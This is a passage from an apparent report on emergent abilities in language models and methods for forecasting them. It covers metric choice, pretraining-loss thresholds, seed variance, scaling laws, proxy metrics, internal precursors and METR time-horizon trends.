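Schaeffer and colleagues checked this account on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scores for exact answers jumped as model size increased. The improvement became smooth when they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact answers.

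Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at the BIG-Bench results that Wei had labelled emergent. More than 92% came from two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other, used for multiple-choice questions, gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. Choosing an option may take a single token, so the p<sup>L</sup> formula isn't needed for the second metric. A model can raise its probability for the right option from 10% to 29% and still score zero if it gives another option 30%. When they rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

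The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it leaves open whether language models can have real ones. Schaeffer made a broader claim to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The evidence supports the paper's narrower claim. The 92% figure describes how researchers had scored the abilities they called emergent, and Schaeffer and colleagues rescored only a few of those abilities.

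### When only the whole answer counts

A partly correct answer is often useless to the person using the model. Someone who needs a sum needs every digit to be right, and someone breaking into a server needs the whole attack to work. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of them necessary, and the model gets each one right with probability p. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the chance of a successful attack rises from 11% to 60%. For the server's owner, this is a large change in a short time, even though the success rate per step rose smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences.

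An all-or-nothing score also doesn't show when the danger begins. With the outside team's twenty attempts, an attacker would have about a 90% chance of at least one success when p is only 0.80, so for this attacker the capability arrives earlier than the single-attempt score suggests. The model size at which a capability seems to appear therefore depends on what users can do after a failure, such as try again.

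Partial credit can also mislead in the opposite direction. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added, so a model can get it right without carrying. Its edit distance will improve, but the model may be no closer to a method that works for the whole sum. A smooth curve may therefore combine progress on several easier skills, and researchers need further tests to show that the model is gradually learning the skill the benchmark is named after.

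The per-token score also doesn't determine the whole-answer score. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, which matters for forecasting. Suppose a model gets 90% of tokens right on average in ten-token answers. The formula, which assumes independence, gives 35% perfect answers. The actual share could be 90% if all the errors fall in the same tenth of the answers, or zero if every answer contains exactly one error.

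### Thresholds in pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found cases where even continuous metrics did not improve from the start, which suggests that all-or-nothing scoring is not the only source of jumps. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, using the same mixture of text, tokenization and architecture. They tested the models on 12 tasks in English and Chinese and compared the scores with pretraining loss instead of model size.

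Du and colleagues found that a small model trained long enough to reach a larger model's pretraining loss did about as well as the larger one. Scores on eight tasks improved from the beginning. The other four tasks were two collections of exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems, and on these all models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed. They therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This fits cases where a small model beats a large one, as Meta's LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU, one of the exam benchmarks, after training on more and better-filtered text.

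Du and colleagues also tried two continuous metrics on the exam questions. The probability the models gave the right option stayed flat until near the same threshold, then began to rise. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement means little. With four options that are equally often correct, a model that always answers A with certainty has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% has 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without using the question at all, and only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing.

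They raise the same objection to the LaMDA results, where they calculate that only the largest model beat guessing. This calculation depends on their assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes more broadly from the exchange that whether a metric is continuous matters less than how its values relate to mastery of the task.

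Du and colleagues have a good answer to the claim that the choice of metric explains everything, but their evidence is narrower than their conclusion. They tried continuous metrics on the exam questions but not on the word problems, where the model has to write out its answer and the p<sup>L</sup> argument is strongest. Scores also rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the threshold marks only where improvement starts.

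Studies of small models offer some support. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that the ability to resume a sequence seen earlier in the input appeared at roughly the same pretraining loss across most model sizes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reported simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These jumps are better evidence that a model changed abruptly than that it abruptly became more useful, because the measures are not scores on tasks that people care about.

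A known threshold would be valuable for early warning, since developers can follow the loss throughout training. But the threshold of 2.2 applies to one mixture of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, and Du and colleagues caution that losses from different mixtures are not directly comparable. They also found the threshold only by training models past it. They trained 28 of their smaller models on no more than 500 billion tokens each, and all 28 stayed close to chance on the four late-starting tasks, so those scores could not have revealed where the threshold was.

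### The same recipe with different results

Most of these graphs show one model at each size, on the assumption that a second training run would have come out much the same. But training involves chance, because the parameters start out random and the examples usually arrive in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025; previously titled *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*) examines what happens when only the seed changes.

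In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models doing well and others badly. Suppose that a successful run scores 95% and a failed one 5%, and that the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score then rises evenly, from 23% to 41%, 59% and 77%. But a developer who trains only one model at each size might get scores of 5%, 5%, 95% and 95%, which look like a sudden jump. With other seeds, the jump could come earlier or later.

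The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which is a continuous measure, so exact-match scoring did not create them. No run succeeded until the models reached a certain depth or width. Successful runs then appeared quite abruptly, but most runs at that size still failed. Some models can therefore learn a capability at a much smaller size than a typical model needs to learn it.

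Repeating the full training of a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, replaced part of its last layers with random numbers, and trained it again on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When the questions made up 5% of the text, most models scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, one group still scored near zero, while another scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. A version with 1.5 billion parameters did so consistently when questions made up only 10% of the text.

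These were repaired models, not independent full training runs, and much of the difference between the groups was in the answer format. But there was a similar split among small models trained from scratch to turn statements into questions. Most of the six-layer models applied the correct grammatical rule every time, while some never did. No one yet knows how much the seed matters for the largest models.

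The Qwen experiment also makes it harder to use pretraining loss as a warning. The 80 models' losses on the exam questions fell into separate clusters, but their general training losses formed a single smooth cluster. Near a threshold, the average loss may therefore not show which side a particular run will end up on. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss had roughly equal scores, but they did not repeat their runs with many seeds. If chance plays this large a part, one small model's failure is weak evidence that others of its size would fail, and forecasts for the next model can only be probabilities.

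### What complexity scientists mean by emergence

Krakauer and colleagues object to how all these researchers use the word. They argue that in physics and the study of complex systems, emergence requires that a new, simpler description of a system becomes possible. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass, without tracking each molecule. The change does not have to be abrupt. Krakauer and colleagues also would not call it emergence when a computer program does nothing useful until someone adds the last missing loop, and then works perfectly.

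They also distinguish systems whose complex behaviour arises from many simple parts following simple rules, such as fluids, from systems that absorb complexity from their surroundings. Language models are the second kind, because training adjusts each parameter to reflect an enormous amount of human writing. The more of the world that writing already describes, the less surprising a model's new abilities are. To establish emergence in such a system, they say, researchers must look inside it for compact structures that explain the behaviour, because test scores alone can't show that any exist.

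Krakauer and colleagues give OthelloGPT as a possible example of emergence. Researchers trained this network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board without being given one. The researchers had not compared networks of different sizes, so the result is unrelated to the jumps in Wei's graphs. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even about this example, because another study found that the representation might be a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves.

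Their definition would help someone who wants to know how far a skill will extend, because a model that has only memorised sums may not be able to do new ones. It is less suitable for deciding when to report a capability. A model may be able to break into a hospital's network using a thousand rules of thumb, and researchers could take years to work out its method.

### Smooth in hindsight and predictable beforehand

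Models may be making progress even when they keep scoring zero on an all-or-nothing test. An evaluator who gives partial credit and asks more questions may see that progress much earlier. To give partial credit, the engineer looking for mismatches could record whether the model sends useful messages to both programs and whether it works out how each one reads them. A sudden rise in one score also doesn't prove that anything changed suddenly inside the model.

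None of this shows that she could have forecast when the model would succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues already had the large models' outputs when they showed that another metric made the curve smooth. A forecaster has to choose the task and the metric before the larger model exists, and then extrapolate. Even a good extrapolation can leave a wide range of outcomes. If she expects the next model to get each of ten steps right with a probability of 0.95, give or take 0.03, the p<sup>L</sup> formula puts its chance of finding a mismatch between 43% and 82%. If nobody has thought to test whether models can find mismatches, she has no curve to extrapolate, even if it would have been smooth.

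In 2022, Wei and colleagues had smooth loss curves but could not predict when task scores would rise. Several groups have since built methods for predicting scores from losses, and the way to judge these methods is by forecasts made before anyone had tested the larger model.

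## Predicting a capability from smaller models and early training

OpenAI had already made forecasts of this kind while training GPT-4. It used scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss or task score to its compute, data or size. A developer trains a series of small models, fits a formula to their results and extends the curve to the much larger model it plans to build.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

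OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions. One was of the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. The formula was

L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + c

where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. OpenAI fitted it to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after training began, without looking at partial results, and the prediction was accurate.

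OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems in Python. The pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts that succeed. OpenAI took the logarithm of each pass rate, averaged the logarithms over a group of problems, and found that the average roughly followed

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC<sup>−k</sup>

where α and k are positive constants. The smaller models here had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

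Averaging the logarithms of pass rates makes progress on hard problems visible early. Suppose a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 0.1%. If the second rate rises tenfold to 1%, the ordinary average barely moves from about 45%, but the average of the logarithms rises from the equivalent of a 3% pass rate to 9.5%. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

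OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. This is good evidence that a developer can forecast improvement in a skill its small models already have to some degree. It provides little evidence about the 15 excluded problems, which are the closest thing in this benchmark to a new capability.

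The report also describes a task whose trend reversed. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the prompt first gives solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The final question might then describe a man who staked $100 on a 5% chance of winning $50 and happened to win. The correct answer is that he should not have taken the bet, but a model that has learned from the examples to judge bets by their outcomes will answer that he should have.

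Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, so anyone who extended the curve would have predicted a further decline. GPT-4 did well instead. OpenAI lists the task under capabilities that "remain hard to predict", even though it had forecast GPT-4's loss accurately.

### Why task scores are harder to predict than loss

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which predictability is lost on multiple-choice benchmarks. Software usually scores these benchmarks by taking the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

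The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the right option out of everything it could write next. The software then divides each listed option's probability by the total for all the listed options to get that option's share. It marks the answer correct if the right option has the largest share.

Here is a made-up question with four options, put to three models of increasing size:

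| Model | Probability of right option | Probabilities of wrong options | Loss on right option | Right option's share | Brier score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 6%, 5%, 4% | 2.30 | 40% | 0.48 | Correct |
| Medium | 20% | 25%, 3%, 2% | 1.61 | 40% | 0.62 | Wrong |
| Large | 40% | 20%, 10%, 10% | 0.92 | 50% | 0.34 | Correct |

The right option's probability doubles from each model to the next, so the loss falls by 0.69 each time, and a forecaster who had seen the first two models could have predicted the third model's loss. The answers go from correct to wrong to correct because the medium model also gives much more probability to one of the wrong options. Forecasting the right option's probability is therefore not enough to predict the score. A model that gives it 40% will be correct if the other 60% is spread evenly over three wrong options, but wrong if it all falls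 on one.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely results on each question correlated with training compute in five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the measure was the log-likelihood of the right option, which is the loss with its sign reversed. Only 40% did when the measure was the right option's share of the total probability given to the listed options. Scoring each answer as correct or incorrect weakened the correlation further.

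The Brier score did not restore predictability. It is continuous, but it is calculated from the shares, which the wrong options have already affected. This qualifies the earlier argument about metrics, since a smooth measure can still be hard to predict.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the swings don't cancel out over a large benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the answer only if one of them was close to beating the right option. They found that wrong options tend to gain probability along with the right one as compute grows, but by amounts that vary over several orders of magnitude. Fitting a separate curve for each wrong option of each question might help, but they leave open whether such curves would extrapolate.

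That explanation applies to multiple-choice tests. A model looking for mismatches between a filter and a server has no list of options to choose from, and its success is hard to forecast because many steps must all go right.

### Predicting scores through the loss, or directly from compute

A two-stage forecast first predicts the loss from compute and then the task score from the loss. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, trained twelve models with between 43 million and 3 billion parameters. They fitted a power law to the final losses. For the second stage they used a straight line:

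score = w<sub>0</sub> + w<sub>1</sub> × loss

Suppose a model scores 40 at a loss of 2.2 and 50 at a loss of 2.0. If the power law predicts a loss of 1.9 for the next model, the straight line through those two points predicts a score of 55.

Predicting the loss from compute, and then the score from the loss, provides more data to fit. On most of the benchmarks, the finished models gave only three data points above chance, too few to fit a reliable curve of score against compute. But Chen and colleagues had also saved partly trained versions of each model (checkpoints), which gave many more pairs of loss and score. On six benchmarks, the method predicted the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 5% and those of a 13-billion-parameter model to within 10%. These errors are relative, so a 10% error on a score of 50 is 5 points. The 13-billion-parameter model used about ten times the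 compute of the largest model in the fit.

For the second stage, Chen and colleagues kept only checkpoints that scored at least 5 points above chance. Their method therefore predicts how quickly a score will rise once it has started rising, and it has no data to fit if every checkpoint scores at chance.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used a two-stage forecast over a longer range, four orders of magnitude of compute, and only slightly underestimated the final model's performance. However, Meta fitted the second stage partly to older models that had used more compute than the small ones trained for the forecast. It therefore had some evidence of how loss related to scores in larger models, which the developer of an unprecedented model would lack.

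Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors from the two stages compound, and that it is better to predict scores from compute directly. If Q is accuracy, their formula is

−ln Q = A/C<sup>α</sup>

with A and α fitted separately for each benchmark. It produces an S-shaped curve, in which accuracy rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. With four options, a raw score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%.

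They tested the formula on twelve popular benchmarks and on models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any model used to fit it. The average error was 2 percentage points, ranging from half a point on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. They too discarded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance.

Chen and colleagues rejected direct prediction because the same amount of compute can produce different scores, depending on how a developer divides it between model size and data. Krajewski and colleagues avoid this problem in their basic formula by fixing the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, and offer a second formula with separate terms for size and data. Chen's direct baseline also used a different curve, a plain power law in the score, so its poor results aren't evidence against the newer formula. For a developer with a fixed training recipe,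 the direct method looks simpler and at least as accurate.

Krajewski and colleagues also extended their formula to predict the chance of at least one success in k attempts at a programming problem. They fitted it to results from small training budgets and at most 32 attempts, and its predictions for the held-out results were off by 2.8 points on average. If the model sometimes succeeds, either of the two teams that disagreed about whether to use one attempt or twenty could use such a formula to forecast the success rate for its preferred number of attempts.

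Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use the benchmark scores of public models instead of training a new series. They reduce these scores to a few underlying measures of general capability. Within each model family, these measures rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, and an S-shaped curve relates them to the score on the task of interest. Outsiders can do this without a developer's help, which makes the method useful to governments. However, it needs many models scored on the same benchmarks, and it offers little basis for prediction when a developer changes its approach.

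### Forecasting a task that current models fail

All of these methods work best after a score has begun to rise. An official who wants early warning needs a forecast before then, and researchers have tried several ways to make one.

Some methods group questions by difficulty because an average score can hide opposing trends. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that as models grew, scores on hard questions often fell before they rose, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped, then rose steadily. At small scales these trends offset each other, so the benchmark seemed to show no progress. Their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, fits separate curves to scores on the easy and hard questions and combines them to predict when the average will rise sharply.

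Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, group questions whose scores change with scale in similar ways. They forecast scores for the groups that behave regularly and use those forecasts to estimate the score on the whole benchmark. This helps with a noisy benchmark, but the estimate for questions that no small model can answer then depends on questions that some small models can. In the paper's 2025 preprint, they also object to forecasts based on loss because the relation between loss and score is inconsistent, and they plot this relation for different model sizes and training schedules.

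A developer can also train current models on the task itself. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that further training on examples of a task makes the ability appear in less capable models, and that using more examples strengthens this effect. They fitted an "emergence law" to this shift and extrapolated it to zero examples to predict when models without this extra training would gain the ability. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether models with up to four times the compute would have it. The engineer could try this with mismatches, but she would need far more than forty pairs of programs, since she can't test on the pairs she trains on.

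Another approach is to test small models on simpler tasks that they can already do. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied this to tool use in *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs*. They looked for simpler tasks on which models' scores varied in the same way as their tool-use scores, then used those tasks to make an early forecast. This works only if the relationship continues to hold in later models.

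Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give a model an expert's written solution and record its predictions for the next token at each point. They might record, for example, how often the expert's next token was among the model's five most likely. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still get better at predicting the expert's steps. Patel and colleagues combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to build 80 proxy metrics.

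They tested these on checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Using checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps, they forecast scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute.

The proxy forecast had the lowest average error, but it was the best of the three on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA it was off by 6.9 points while the compute forecast was almost exact, and on ARC Easy it was off by 4.9 points while the loss forecast was off by 0.1. Patel and colleagues describe the proxies as comparable even where another method did better, which is too generous in these two cases. Still, nobody could have known in advance which method would do best on which benchmark, and that is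 a reason to prefer the one with the lowest average error.

In a separate test on harder reasoning problems, the proxies ranked 18 existing models with an average rank correlation of 0.81, against 0.36 for loss on general text. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. Ranking existing models is easier than forecasting a new one. The long-range forecast covered one model's training run and included no hard reasoning tasks. Patel and colleagues have not tested the method on agents.

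This is still the most practical of the methods for the engineer, because she can use it even when models score zero. She could ask a security specialist to write out how he found each of the forty mismatches, then measure whether successive models assign higher probability to his steps. The method requires a person or a stronger model that can already do the task.

### Precursors inside the model

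The methods described so far use a model's outputs or their probabilities. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) instead watches for an internal component that a capability depends on.

The capability is induction, which here means continuing a pattern by copying from earlier in the text. If "Okafor" followed the most recent "Ms", a model with this capability predicts "Okafor" after the next "Ms". Induction builds on a component that forms first, called a previous-token head, which earlier research had identified. At each token, this head gives the model information about the token before it.

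Howe trained 30 small two-layer models, identical except for their random seeds, on an artificial language. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. He recorded when the precursor crossed a fixed threshold in each run, and the runs crossed it in almost the same order as they acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median gap between the crossing and induction was 975 steps, or about 15% of training.

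A rule based on training loss achieved the same correlation, even though its median warning was only 50 steps. It ranked the runs correctly because it detected the change as it was happening. Howe had planned to judge the forecasts by correlation alone, which he reports was a mistake because a forecast also has to be early.

He used half the runs to set a range of 300 steps for the expected date, and the range was correct for all 15 of the others. This improves on guessing the same date for every run, which could have been wrong by almost 900 steps. He then applied the same rule, unchanged, to new models. It was right for all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and for 9 out of 10 with a new artificial language.

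Howe also tested the rule on models that could not acquire induction. At first it raised no false alarms. He then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, and the precursor formed in all ten models that could not acquire induction. Requiring an early behavioural sign of the ability at the same time as the precursor removed these false alarms. A component that is necessary for a dangerous skill can therefore be poor evidence that the skill is coming if the model has other uses for it.

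The fixed warning time also failed when Howe changed the speed of training. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, made the gap between the alarm and induction 2.27 times as long. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, so an alarm at step 5,000 predicts induction at about step 5,950. The rule then passed a test on five new runs.

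Howe is the only author, and he kept the record of his predictions in his own public repository, not with an outside body. The experiments cover one capability in very small models. He found the same order of events in public models from three families, but each configuration had only one run, so these models couldn't show whether the precursor predicts when the capability will appear in a particular run. He also says that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Nobody has identified a component whose formation would indicate that a model is about to become good at finding mismatches.

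### How often the forecasts hold

The successes above come from benchmarks and settings that researchers chose. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often such laws work across a wider range of tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 study found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Performance on others improves abruptly, worsens with scale, or worsens and then improves, as it did on Hindsight Neglect.

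This is compatible with the small errors that Krajewski and colleagues found, because they tested twelve popular benchmarks, used one recipe at a time, and extrapolated less than tenfold. A task that doesn't fit one curve may also fit a different one. But a forecaster doesn't know which group a new task belongs to, so the 39% is a better guide to the odds than an error averaged over familiar benchmarks.

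*Small-Scale Experiments* examines the first stage, predicting loss, which researchers usually regard as the dependable part. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters while varying their hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate. They found no usable scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. A law was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a developer who tunes small models carelessly may conclude that they can't be used for prediction.

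Even with good tuning, long extrapolations were unreliable. The fitted laws held over about one order of magnitude. Repeating the fit with independent samples of runs and extending the curves further gave predictions that diverged, mainly because the samples gave very different values for the loss that remains with unlimited compute. OpenAI's accurate forecast over four orders of magnitude is a single success by one developer, using a carefully controlled series of models, and doesn't show how often others would succeed.

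The second stage relies on Du and colleagues' report that models with equal loss have equal capability. Lourie and colleagues accept that this holds even across architectures, but warn that it fails when the training data changes. Chen and colleagues had already encountered this problem when they varied the proportion of code in their training text. A model might get better at predicting code and worse at predicting ordinary prose, so that its abilities change but its average loss doesn't. They therefore predicted the loss on each kind of text separately, and most of their forecasts for models with up to 7 billion parameters then had errors within 10%. Developers often change their training data, and a new kind of data is one of the more likely sources of a new skill.

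Proxy metrics may help here. Patel and colleagues used tiny models to predict which of two collections of training text would produce the better billion-parameter model. Across pairs drawn from 25 collections, their predictions were right more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and used about one hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Developers can use this method to choose training data, but it doesn't predict what the resulting model will be able to do.

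In most of these tests, the results to be predicted already existed while the researchers were developing their methods. Chen, Krajewski, Patel and their colleagues held back results from larger or later models, but researchers in that position may still settle on a formula that happens to fit those results. OpenAI and Howe registered their predictions in advance. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped others would do the same.

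### Unnamed tasks, later training and new harnesses

Every capability forecast described here starts with a task somebody has named and some material for measuring it, and the company that never thought of mismatches has neither. OpenAI needed programming problems that small models could occasionally solve, Patel and colleagues needed expert solutions, and Howe needed to know which component to watch.

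A developer can predict a model's loss without choosing a task, but a loss forecast only estimates how much better the next model will predict text. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss and still could not foresee the reversal on Hindsight Neglect. To predict how well a model will find mismatches, a developer also needs a curve relating loss to success at finding them, and building that curve requires a test. The same is true of the general measures that Ruan and colleagues extract from public benchmarks.

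A broad set of tests can give some indirect warning. If forecasts for programming, reasoning about networks and finding ordinary software flaws all rise sharply, the engineer has reason to expect related skills to improve too. Patel and colleagues found some support for this kind of transfer when a combination of proxies they chose using four benchmarks also ranked models well on two others. They still needed solutions to the problems in those two, so somebody must already have named the skills being tested. None of the methods can list capabilities that nobody has thought of.

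Most of the forecasts also stop at the end of pretraining. This may have mattered less in 2023, when OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining and that later training with human feedback made little difference. Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach skills such as long reasoning, and a curve fitted to pretrained models does not account for it. Patel and colleagues did forecast proxy metrics through the later training of a reasoning model, with small errors, up to nearly twice the compute of the checkpoints they used. However, they were extending a curve through a stage that had already begun, and they forecast the proxy there rather than the benchmark score.

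The effect of a new harness is even harder to predict. GPT-6 Astra's two sets of scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same weights in different harnesses, so no formula based on training compute, loss or internal components could have predicted the gap between them. A forecaster could fit a curve to small models' results with a given harness, but only after someone had built it. The engineer might correctly forecast that the next model will find no mismatches from source code alone, but that forecast could become irrelevant as soon as a colleague wrote software that let the model send messages to both programs.

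## Forecasting capabilities from trends and expert judgement

Outsiders can rarely fit curves to a developer's small models, but they can extrapolate from the scores of finished systems. Those scores already reflect better training, better harnesses and more computing time per answer, so a trend fitted to them accounts for further improvements of this kind as long as they continue at the same pace. People can also forecast by judgement, using trends, news and their knowledge of the subject.

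### One score from many benchmarks

Any single benchmark makes a short trend, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones soon score near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a way to join many benchmarks together. Epoch AI uses it, on a different scale, for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

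score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) produces an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. In their results, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula gives GPT-4 a score of 23% and GPT-5 a score of 88%.

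Two benchmarks become comparable once some model has a score on both. Suppose an old test and a new one each have a slope of 3. Model A scores 50% on the old test and model C scores 50% on the new one. Model B scores 95% on the old test and 20% on the new. B's capability is then 0.98 units above the old test's difficulty and 0.46 below the new test's. So C is 1.44 units more capable than A, although they have no test in common.

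Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Capability grew steadily over time, although the fit uses neither release dates nor compute and so doesn't force this pattern. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the trend gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

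Ho and colleagues also tested the method on past data, choosing September 2024 as a deliberately hard cutoff. A line fitted to data up to that date slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived just then. In the full data, the growth rate almost doubles around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI measured growth of about 15 points a year on its published index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so a straight line at that rate would put the best model of September 2026 at about 166. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The aggregate trend has been a good guide, at least over this period.

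An official might also want to know when the trend speeds up. In simulations, Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months. But their detector raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no change, so they recommend it only for flagging cases for a closer look.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, uses the same S-shaped curve but measures difficulty in human working time. The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model several times on every task. It then fits

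chance of success = σ(β(log<sub>2</sub> h − log<sub>2</sub> t))

where t is the human time for the task and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon.

A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 would succeed on about 86% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes and about 14% of tasks that take 16 hours. Its horizon at an 80% success rate would be about 24 minutes. These times all refer to how long a person takes, and the model itself may take much less time.

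METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date, fits a straight line, and calculates the doubling time from the slope. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of about 196 days for all models since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports roughly four months. The UK AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% success.

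METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. If the doubling time is d days, the horizon a year later should be 12 × 2<sup>365/d</sup> hours:

| Reading of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 43 hours |
| Anthropic | about 4 months | 8 times | 96 hours |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 204 hours |

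The three forecasts equal about one week, two and a half weeks, and five weeks of skilled work, at 40 hours a week. All three start from the same model, and they differ almost entirely because their trend lines start in different years. A line from 2019 includes years when progress was slower, while a line from 2024 depends on fewer models. The starting model's horizon is also uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% change in the starting horizon would change each forecast by 20%, whereas the choice of trend changes the forecast almost fivefold.

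Nobody can currently check these forecasts with METR's tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present set, and it lists Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours". Few of the tasks are that long, so the task length at which a strong model's success falls to 50% is at or beyond the limit of the data. Evaluators also dispute the figure for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even on the slowest of the three trends, a 12-hour horizon would grow past 16 hours in less than three months.

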